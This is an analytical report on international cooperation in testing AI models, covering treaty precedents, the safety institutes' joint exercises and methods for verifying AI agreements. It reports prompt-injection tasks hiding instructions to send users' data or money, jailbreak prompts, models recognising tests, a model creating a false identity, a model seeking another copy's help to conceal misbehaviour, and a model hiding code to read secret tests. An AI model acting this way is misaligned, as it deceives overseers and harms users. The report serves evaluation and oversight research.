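The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned more from a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

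The rule is hard to check. It forbids biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a violation often depends on purpose, and a vaccine factory may use the same equipment as a weapons plant. Weighing stocks would not help much either, because a country could destroy its stockpile, keep a tube of culture in a freezer and grow more later. Given enough nutrients, bacteria that divide every half hour can increase about a millionfold (2²⁰) in ten hours.

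Negotiations on a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a text that would have created a new organisation, required members to declare relevant facilities, and provided for random visits and investigations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that it would do little to catch cheats but would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Both objections had some merit, and they again show the conflict between transparency and security. The talks collapsed. In 2006 the members agreed to set up a support unit in Geneva, initially with three staff.

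The convention has had some effect, since no government now openly defends having biological weapons. But after half a century, the ban still has no inspectorate, though almost everyone accepts it. The discovery of a huge violation led to years of talks, whereas the discovery in Iraq led to new inspection rights. One likely reason is that the IAEA already had trained inspectors and established practices that governments could extend, while anyone trying to verify the biological ban had to build an organisation from nothing.

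### A laboratory that stayed a laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for most of them to build alone, and European physicists were leaving for the United States. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and a council of their representatives sets the programme. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members therefore have few secrets to protect from one another and little need for inspection.

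CERN has been a great scientific success. Its membership has roughly doubled, and its researchers found the Higgs boson in 2012. But it has gained no authority over its members' own physics programmes or anything else, and few people have asked it to. This is an almost pure case of encapsulation. CERN's influence spread by imitation. The European Southern Observatory, founded in 1962, took CERN as its model but remained a separate organisation under its own member governments, an outcome Schmitter would call spill-around.

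Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI". RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no agreement on the form or purpose of such a body and sorted the proposals into five concepts. CERN appeals partly as an example of rich countries pooling money for equipment that scientists want. It is therefore a reasonable precedent for shared computing power or basic research on how to test AI models, but a poor one for testing commercial models before release, when evaluators may have good reasons to keep the results secret.

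### The cases side by side

The years in the table run from the signing or founding of each body.

| Body | What members shared | How they measured it | Who held the secrets | Outside pressure | Authority that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community (1951) | A market in two products | Tonnes and prices | Companies | Fear of German industrial power | Binding powers at once; a wider market after 7 years, with a weaker executive |
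| Defence Community (signed 1952) | An army | It never began work | Governments | The Korean War, over before the vote | None |
| Euratom (1957) | Nuclear research, supply and inspection | Weight of material | Governments and reactor builders | Fear of oil shortages, which soon passed | Strong inspection from the start, but no wider role |
| ICAO (1944) | Aviation standards | Audits of national regulators | Few secrets | Safety concerns; US assessments of foreign regulators | Mandatory audits after 54 years |
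| IAEA (1957) | Nuclear safeguards | Weight of material | Governments | Fear of more nuclear powers; Iraq | Comprehensive safeguards after 13 years; optional wider access after 40 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A ban | No agreed measure | Governments and drug companies | The Soviet programme | No inspectorate; a small support unit after 34 years |
| CERN (1954) | A laboratory | Published results | Nobody | Cost, and competition from the United States | None outside the laboratory |

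Having a good way to measure something does not seem to be enough to make cooperation spread. Euratom and the IAEA both measure nuclear material, but only the IAEA's authority grew much after its founding, and that growth stayed within nuclear safeguards. Lacking a way to measure seems to matter more, since the one ban that nobody could readily check never acquired inspectors. But governments' reluctance to admit inspectors may matter as much in that case as the technical difficulty.

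Most earlier technical bodies gained more authority over their original task, a pattern Schmitter calls build-up. ICAO began auditing aviation safety, and the IAEA gained better ways to look for nuclear material. Only the European Coal and Steel Community was followed by a large extension into other subjects, and historians dispute whether it caused that extension. A more realistic outcome for the Network would be to gain better access to AI models and firmer rules for testing them, without ever governing anything else. That would still matter a great deal if the main dangers are ones that testing covers.

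Of the earlier cases, aviation is the closest to AI testing in method, because institutes that begin with voluntary assessments could expose weak supervision and so create demand for mandatory ones. The plan by Trager and colleagues to certify jurisdictions already borrows from aviation. The resemblance is weakest on secrecy, because a frontier model's weights are worth stealing, unlike a country's procedure for licensing pilots.

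Undeclared activity is a problem for AI testing, as it was for nuclear inspectors in Iraq. An institute that tests a model learns only about the model the developer supplied, and the developer may be running a more capable one elsewhere. Obligations are also unequal in both cases. Under the NPT, the countries with the most dangerous technology accepted the least inspection. Similarly, most Network members depend on a country that could refuse them access to its models.

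The detection problem for AI is closer to the one for biology. Copying a model is easier than growing a culture, and the same model may help one user design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Commercial secrecy would cause much the same trouble as it did in the 2001 negotiations on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Training is easier to detect because a leading model still requires large data centres, which are harder to hide than a freezer of cultures, but monitoring those centres would not reveal copies of a trained model.

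The European cases resemble AI mainly in their politics. Like steelmakers in the 1950s, AI developers are a small group of companies that their governments regard as national assets. European governments promised open competition in steel but quietly subsidised their own producers. A government could similarly support common AI tests but apply them leniently to a domestic developer. Military uses of AI raise the same problem as Euratom, since an agreement that exempts defence may not cover the most worrying systems.

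### How much these cases can prove

The cases can suggest mechanisms and give reasons to doubt simple theories, but they can't establish a cause. The comparison covers seven organisations and at least five conditions that might matter. Even if each condition is either present or absent, five conditions allow 32 combinations, most of which have no example. Euratom and the Defence Community had the same members as the Coal and Steel Community, so membership can't explain their different results. But they also differed from it in subject, timing and public attention, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

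The choice of cases is also a problem because these are among the best-known international bodies, and people remember them partly because something dramatic happened to them. Schmitter's count of hundreds or even thousands of encapsulated organisations suggests that a technical body chosen at random would be much less likely to spread than this small group implies. The one apparent success, the Coal and Steel Community, is also open to dispute. Haas saw it as political integration in progress, but Alter and Steinberg, looking back over its whole life, saw a framework that governments used when it suited them. If Alter and Steinberg are right, the comparison contains no clear example of spillover.

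European integration also took place under American protection. The United States kept troops in Western Europe and NATO dealt with the Soviet threat, so France and Germany could share control of heavy industry without having to organise a joint defence. The historian James describes the years around 1950 as exceptionally dangerous, with a real threat of nuclear war. That danger gave Western Europeans a reason to cooperate, and the alliance made it safer to do so. Several Network members have a similar relationship with Washington today. The United States and China have no common protector, so Europe's experience offers little evidence about an agreement between them.

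The deepest difference is in what inspectors measure. Removing a kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. Plutonium also has the same mass whoever weighs it, within the accuracy of the scales, whereas a model's score depends partly on how testers elicit its capabilities. Advanced chips are more like nuclear material because inspectors can count them, but the count shows only how much computing someone could do.

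Writers on the nuclear analogy already stress its limits, and the Institute for Law & AI raises a broader objection to copying organisations founded decades ago. Governments now often prefer to extend an existing body or norm, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Too few governments may be willing today to ratify a design that worked in 1957.

People who copy a mature institution can also overlook the work that preceded it. The Institute for Law & AI cites Roberts, who makes this argument about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which many people want to copy for AI. Governments created that panel after almost two decades of international scientific assessments. ICAO's audits likewise relied on fifty years of agreed standards, and the IAEA's wider inspections relied on decades of routine ones. The Network's first common standard, by contrast,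 dates from July 2026.

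## What the joint tests of AI models did and found

In Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together as possible steps. Governments were therefore considering incident monitoring from the start, although it comes late in the progression from a common method to common authority, but none promised to do it.

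The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the Network at the same summit. CSIS reported that Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul statement, were potential members, but neither was among the ten governments at the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. Kenya took part in that meeting although it had not signed the statement. China did not sign the statement or join the Network.

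The members made the United States their first chair. Their four priorities were safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting tests, and sharing information with a wider range of countries, according to a launch fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute. Governments and private funders also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, with each funder controlling its own share. At the same time, the United States announced a domestic taskforce, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, to test models for national-security risks. It therefore had a body outside the Network for its most sensitive testing from the beginning.

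### Three teams and one model

In the Network's pilot test in October and November 2024, staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. They used public benchmarks that they knew were probably too easy, because they wanted to see whether the three institutes could run the same test and get the same results.

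The American, British and Singaporean teams at first got different scores for the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4 per cent for the American team, 94.8 for the British and 89.9 for the Singaporean. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, so more than 60 per cent of the errors it had first recorded came from the test rather than the model.

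A second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about short passages, including some whose answers aren't in the passage. The American team scored Llama at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had spent longer improving their instructions and had let the model reason before answering, while the other two teams had given it basic instructions. No team had made a mistake this time. If a law required extra review for any model that scored above 80, Llama would have needed the review in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore, although all three teams had followed the same broad strategy.

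The American team also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had written its examples of reasoning only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. After discussing the results, members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and the next exercise relied on native speakers.

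### The same request in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (10 February 2025).

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The teams translated 699 English prompts into nine languages, including Japanese, French, Telugu and Kiswahili, although some languages got only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Singapore put them to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was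 acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its verdicts.

Human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but none fell more than about 10 to 15 per cent behind. The models were weakest at handling attempts to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. On privacy, results in English were 8 to 14 per cent below those in the best of the other languages.

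The automated judge disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu answers and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones. They disagreed most often over answers in which the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model mixed practical tips with advice to consult a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warnings, while the human checker thought the answer encouraged the test.

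The human verdicts were also an imperfect standard. Most languages had only a few checkers, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and the results come from a single run in each language. Translating a common list of forbidden requests also doesn't settle which country's rules apply. Canadian staff, who handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired in 2016.

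### Agents

In July 2025 the members published a third exercise, on agents, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls their largest to date. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

For the first part, Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send somebody the user's data or money. A third group consisted of innocent but carelessly worded requests, such as one to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. A model passed if it refused the criminal tasks, ignored the hidden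 instructions, and either finished the careless tasks safely or asked for clarification.

The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the time on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These rates are lower than those in the earlier exercise on conversation. An agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing an innocent task or using its tools incorrectly, so the pass rate reflects competence as well as safety. Agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a rate of 46 per cent by about 8 points either way.

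Automated judging was harder in the agent tests than with conversations. On average, one judge model disagreed with human checkers in about 23 per cent of cases and another in about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. Both judged innocent a request to move money out of stolen accounts. If 23 per cent of verdicts were wrong and all the errors were lenient, a true pass rate of 46 per cent would appear as 69 per cent. Some agents noticed that the environment was a simulation, and at least one created a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly.

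British, Australian and EU staff ran the cybersecurity tests on two downloadable models, which the published results call E and F. In each task, the model had to break into a computer system and find a short string of text hidden there. E solved about 68 per cent of the tasks in the easier of two benchmarks and about 11 per cent in the harder one, and F did slightly worse on both. The teams then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and rewording the instructions each made almost no difference.

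The randomness setting mattered more, but the published accounts differ on which model it affected. UK AISI says that F got worse as its answers became more random and that E hardly changed. Seah and colleagues say the opposite, and their detailed results support them, since E's average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest settings. UK AISI probably swapped the labels in its summary. Outsiders can't rerun the test to check, because the members did not name the models. In the multilingual exercise, the members named both models but did not say which had earned which score.

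Some failures again came from the test. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions mentioned a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py". A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of E's failures and 40 per cent of F's. On about half of the easier tasks, each model also succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on chance. The fraud and multilingual results call for caution because they come from single runs.

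| Exercise | Models | Material | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of 10 languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of 9 languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
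| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two, unnamed | 119 tasks | Britain, the EU, Australia |

The division of labour made the institutes somewhat dependent on each other. Singapore could run a test in Kiswahili or Korean, but it relied on partners to judge the answers. Neofunctionalists would look for this kind of dependence, although Singapore could have hired translators instead. No institute needed a partner to obtain the named models, because anyone could download them.

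### The missing member

The reports on the second and third exercises list nine members as participants, as do Australia's pages on the exercises, and the United States is not among them. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* says that ten countries took part, but that number may be the size of the Network.

The United States was absent but had not withdrawn. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those who met in Vancouver in July 2025, when the members released the results on agents. The cybersecurity teams also used American code to run the harder of their two benchmarks. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 may explain the absence, although the work on languages had probably begun before then, since the first results came out three weeks later.

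The new administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the centre to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the centre takes part in the Network to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In 2024 the American government had described the Network as a way to align countries on safe innovation and avoid a patchwork of rules.

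NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST had set up this group of companies, universities and other organisations alongside the institute. Its new purpose is to expand work on measurement, which the administration hopes will promote the development of AI. One of its six task groups deals with chemical and biological security, so the consortium still covers at least one serious safety subject. Outsiders could not easily judge how much its work had changed, because NIST had not published records of its meetings or achievements.

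### From safety institutes to a science of measurement

The Network changed its name in December 2025, at a members' meeting in San Diego hosted by the American centre. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became coordinator at the same time. The change also removed "safety institutes" from the Network's name six months after the American centre had stopped calling itself a safety institute, though no member gave that as a reason.

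The members' stated aims changed along with the name. In 2024 they wanted a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", and their agenda covered AI-generated content and risk assessment as well as testing. By February 2026 they described their purpose as strengthening the science behind evaluations, and the points they agreed on that month dealt only with how to run and report evaluations.

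The AI Security Institute published the list of eight points along with five open questions. Most of the points are scientific common sense. For example, evaluators should know why they are running a test, report uncertainty, read transcripts for errors and write conclusions that a policymaker can understand. Members also agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, which the anonymous tests of 2025 had not allowed. The open questions are more contentious, and include whether a test should start from a theory of how a model might cause harm and how evaluators should test a finished product as opposed to the model inside it.

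For their Seoul meeting in July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed guidance that addresses some of the problems the pilot exposed. The guidance separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators grade them. Grading should always be the same when evaluators compare models. Instructions and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because wording that suits one model may not suit another. Under this guidance, the three teams of 2024 would have had to extract and score the mathematics answers in the same way. They could still have given different instructions on the reading test, but would have had to document each change and its effect.

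The guidance also reflects what members learned about automated judges. It recommends that evaluators check a judge model against human verdicts on a representative sample, and ask beforehand whether automation will push them towards whatever is easy to score. But the guidance is for existing tests, and members wrote it mainly for independent evaluators who serve businesses and governments. It leaves out agents, the subject of the largest joint exercise, where judge models and humans disagreed most.

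Several members took up the open questions separately. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute advised evaluators with little money to begin by asking what result would change a decision. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that testing whole products deserves more attention because people use AI through them. The institute had discussed product testing with the other directors in San Diego. The other institutes have not adopted either view as a common rule.

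The United States had considerable influence on the guidance, the first common standard, although it had stayed out of two joint exercises. Members built the guidance on a NIST document about automated benchmarks, and NIST says the agreement reached in San Diego reflected much of the American centre's own work. Moravcsik would expect the government that needs an agreement least to get its way. A simpler explanation is that NIST routinely writes measurement standards and had a draft ready.

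### What institutes tell one another

The Seoul statement of 2024 left each government to share information about models "as appropriate", and the members have never published a fuller rule. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposed one for the UK and US institutes, which had the most to share. Each institute would share a piece of information with the Network unless it might be a company's property or a leak could help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones. The institute would withhold such information from the Network for the time being, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Officials would decide unclear cases one by one.

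| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing and risk-management standards, testing software, definitions of an incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, results on models already released |
| Do not share by default | Results on unreleased models, access to those models, company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

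The items that Thurnherr would share freely are the ones the members have worked on together. The Network would need the items at the bottom of the list for guaranteed access and incident reporting. Thurnherr is cautious mainly because the British and American institutes depend on companies' goodwill. A company might stop cooperating with its own government if that government shared the company's secrets with nine others. Thurnherr recognises that this concern would matter much less if a law required companies to cooperate, but the security risk of a leak would remain.

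The Canadian institute was more open to sharing detailed findings in July 2026. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), applies the institute's idea of selective disclosure by recommending different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. The public might learn only in general terms how evaluators got round a model's safeguards. The developer, or a government institute in the Network, could receive the working method through a secure channel. Thurnherr would leave detailed methods of this kind to case-by-case decisions.

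The Canadian institute also suggests that Network members could keep test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. If ten institutes relied on one secret set of questions, a leak from any of them would spoil it for all, so they would have a practical reason to agree on security rules and perhaps to inspect one another's arrangements. So far this is one member's suggestion, and Canada may find it easier to favour sharing than the United States does, because most of the secrets at stake belong to American companies.

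### More technique, no more authority

The members took twenty months after their first meeting to reach a common standard, the second of five steps on the scale of institutions. By July 2026, they had not reached any of the three higher steps. Leadership had passed only from one national government to another.

The members' technical work grew much faster. They began with school mathematics and a downloadable model, and eight months later they were testing whether agents would commit fraud in Telugu. Each exercise built on the one before. The language teams followed up the pilot's poor results outside English. After criticism of the multilingual test, the agent teams added a second judge model and hid the automated verdicts from the human checkers. This is the kind of functional pressure that Haas described, but it only led the members to improve their tests. None of these difficulties led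 them to ask for a stronger common body, and they could usually solve them by exchanging code or holding another meeting.

In Schmitter's terms, since 2024 the level of authority has not changed and the range of subjects has, if anything, narrowed. That is close to encapsulation, though two years is a short time to judge. The agreement has had some depth, since Singapore corrected a score it might otherwise have published, but it has not yet required any member to make a significant sacrifice. No published joint exercise has involved a model known to be unreleased, and no result is known to have delayed a product.

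Members plan to produce guidance on agents next, which could put more strain on the present arrangement. Only a full transcript shows whether an agent failed, gave up or ran into a missing file, but the transcript of an attack on a realistic computer system may also help a real attacker. Institutes that want to compare such results will have to decide whether to trust one another with the transcripts.

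## What can be verified about an AI model and its developer

Even full transcripts would not give a foreign government everything it needs to rely on a partner's test. Suppose Britain tests an unreleased American model, finds nothing alarming and sends Japan the scores and all the logs. Japan can't tell from these whether its citizens will use the model that Britain tested, or whether the developer is running a more capable one that no outsider has seen. In a brief summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board also wants outsiders to be able to confirm how developers train a system, what it can do and whether anyone has tested its safety properly.

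### Six facts behind a shared result

| What Japan would need to know | Evidence that would help | Who can get it now |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | A digital fingerprint of each | The developer |
| The evaluators brought out its full ability | Settings, logs and a second team's attempt | The evaluators, and partners with the same access |
| The test was not in the training data | The training data, or signs that the model remembers the questions | The developer has the data; anyone with access can look for signs |
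| The model behaves in use as it did under test | Records of use and incident reports | The developer and, in part, its customers |
| The company has no more capable model in-house | Records of all large training runs; staff testimony | The developer; intelligence agencies in part |
| The developer kept agreed limits on training | Chip counts and records of what the chips computed | The developer and the data-centre owner |

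The model's identity looks easiest to check. Standard cryptography can reduce a model's weights to a short string that changes if any of the weights change. If Britain recorded the string for the model it tested, Japan could compare it with the string for the model on sale. But somebody has to compute that second string on the developer's machines. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that developers generally give evaluators only "black box" access, so evaluators can ask the model questions and see its answers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a dishonest developer might recognise evaluators by their questions or internet addresses, though this may be hard, and rig what they see.

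Nobody can prove that elicitation was adequate, so Japan would get its best evidence by having its own staff attempt it. They would need the same access as the British.

Leaked test questions are easier to detect than to rule out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for leaks from a benchmark of 500 problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the problem in some cases. Google's model did so for one problem given only its identification number. A reproduced solution proves that the model has seen it, but a model may also have trained on solutions it doesn't reproduce.

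A model's behaviour in use is harder for outsiders to check. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. The developer can monitor the model after testing, but outsiders see only what the developer chooses to report. OpenAI told the American evaluation organisation METR about incidents with its model GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, but warned that a cleaner record in a later model could mean either that the model behaved better or that it had learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which, and a normal pre-release test doesn't provide that.

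### How uncertain an honest measurement can be

Results can be hard to interpret even when the developer cooperates. METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks the model hid code in its submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

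METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The estimates depend heavily on the longest tasks, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of these.

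A government that set a 50-hour limit would allow the model under METR's usual rule and stop it under either of the other two. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared, so its judgement depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

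Benchmark scores can also be wrong because the questions are faulty. SWE-bench Pro asks models to change real software and then runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for the benchmark with the leaked questions, but withdrew the recommendation in July because many of the tasks were broken. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and the review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken. Some of the hidden tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, while others accept incomplete solutions.

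The best models' score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes, but by OpenAI's two counts only 482 or 531 tasks were sound. So at least 56 passes, and perhaps more than 100, must have been on broken tasks. Some of these solutions may still have been good, but the score doesn't show how many.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole benchmark, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. This may differ from OpenAI's result partly because the two audits used different definitions. Without the tasks whose main fault was overly lax tests, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23 and 25 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions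 from the projects' histories.

Comparable scores do not protect against such faults. Ten institutes could run SWE-bench Pro the same way, get the same result and all be wrong about the model.

### What rivals could work on together

Joint evaluation may also be a poor starting point for governments that distrust each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four possible areas of cooperation: common protocols, shared infrastructure, evaluations and research on verification methods. It assesses whether cooperation in each might speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

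Protocols did well because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. They could cover developers' safety frameworks, the definition of an incident, or standards for protecting model weights. The main danger is that a country might shape a standard to favor its own companies.

Research on verification also did fairly well. It mostly produces ways to confirm existing claims, so it need not uncover new abilities. The risks are that engineers may need details of a rival's chips, and that a partner could hide a flaw in the tools that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

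Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A rival could use computing power lent for safety research to build something harmful, or could tamper with shared software. Sharing software for running tests is safer. The Network's pilot exercise used programs that the British and Singaporean members had each developed.

Cooperating on evaluations is risky partly because sharing techniques for eliciting a model's abilities may help improve a rival's models. For example, asking models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems may reveal national secrets, and joint tests can give a partner access to the model and the machines it runs on. Tests for bias or false content carry less risk.

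Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification research and protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise governments to avoid those two areas. Their conclusion is an expert judgement supported by examples, and they weighed risks without comparing benefits. Cooperation on verification has some precedent in the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists tested nuclear verification methods together.

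This conclusion weakens the hope that joint testing will eventually bring in China, because the Network began in one of the harder areas for cooperation. It has so far kept to the safer parts, such as testing downloadable models across languages, and its members have less to fear from one another than the United States and China do. Joint tests of leading models for cyber or biological dangers would be much harder to extend to a rival. A group that wanted Chinese participation early might do better to start with a common definition of an incident, or with research on how to check a training run.

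But countries can agree to do such research more easily than they can agree to use its results. American and Chinese engineers could design a tamper-proof power meter together without either country agreeing to install it.

### Checking training and use on a large scale

To show that a developer has kept a limit on training, or has no stronger model in reserve, a verifier needs evidence about everything the developer's computers have been doing. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the IAEA's for this purpose and restricted it to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Companies would first declare, in confidence, which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. The verifier would then check four things:

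- the declared work is what the chips actually did
- that work complied with the rules
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work
- nobody has an undeclared cluster

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. Suppose a verifier initially thinks a state is as likely to comply as not, and then finds nothing wrong. If even the weakest check catches 90 per cent of breaches and never raises a false alarm, the verifier can be about 91 per cent confident of compliance. If the search for undeclared clusters catches only 20 per cent, that confidence falls to about 56 per cent, however good the other three checks are. Baker and colleagues give 90 per cent as an example of what a verifier might accept.

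**Chip counts and location.** Advanced chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, and they have fewer other uses than electricity. Owners could register them, and inspectors could confirm that they had not moved. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a review, separates methods that need little or no access from the suspected state, methods that need its permission, and methods that rely on rules about hardware. Governments can look for large data centres without permission, using satellites and intelligence, but they can rarely learn in any detail what the chips are computing this way. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which would give inspectors many more places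 to find.

Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors first examine a data centre intensively to confirm that the building, equipment and connections match their description. Cameras, seals and other sensors would then monitor for tampering without recording what the chips compute. Inspectors would return when the owner wanted to change the equipment, when the other side demanded a visit, or at random. Some monitoring could leak secrets. For example, power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal data from a running model, so meters would have to report only totals.

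Special functions on a developer's AI chips, or separate devices on the network between them, could produce cryptographic fingerprints of the data and code as the chips run. The developer would keep the originals and later load them into a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured. A program there would confirm that the originals matched the fingerprints and test whether they complied with the rules. Only a short answer, such as "pass", would leave the data centre, so the developer would keep its secrets. The verifier could also hide its test questions so that nobody could prepare for them.

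The verifier could also repeat selected parts of a training run to check whether they gave the declared result, and use power meters to estimate the cluster's total computing. If a cluster of 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, a 10 per cent error in that estimate could hide 1,000 chips doing secret work for the whole period.

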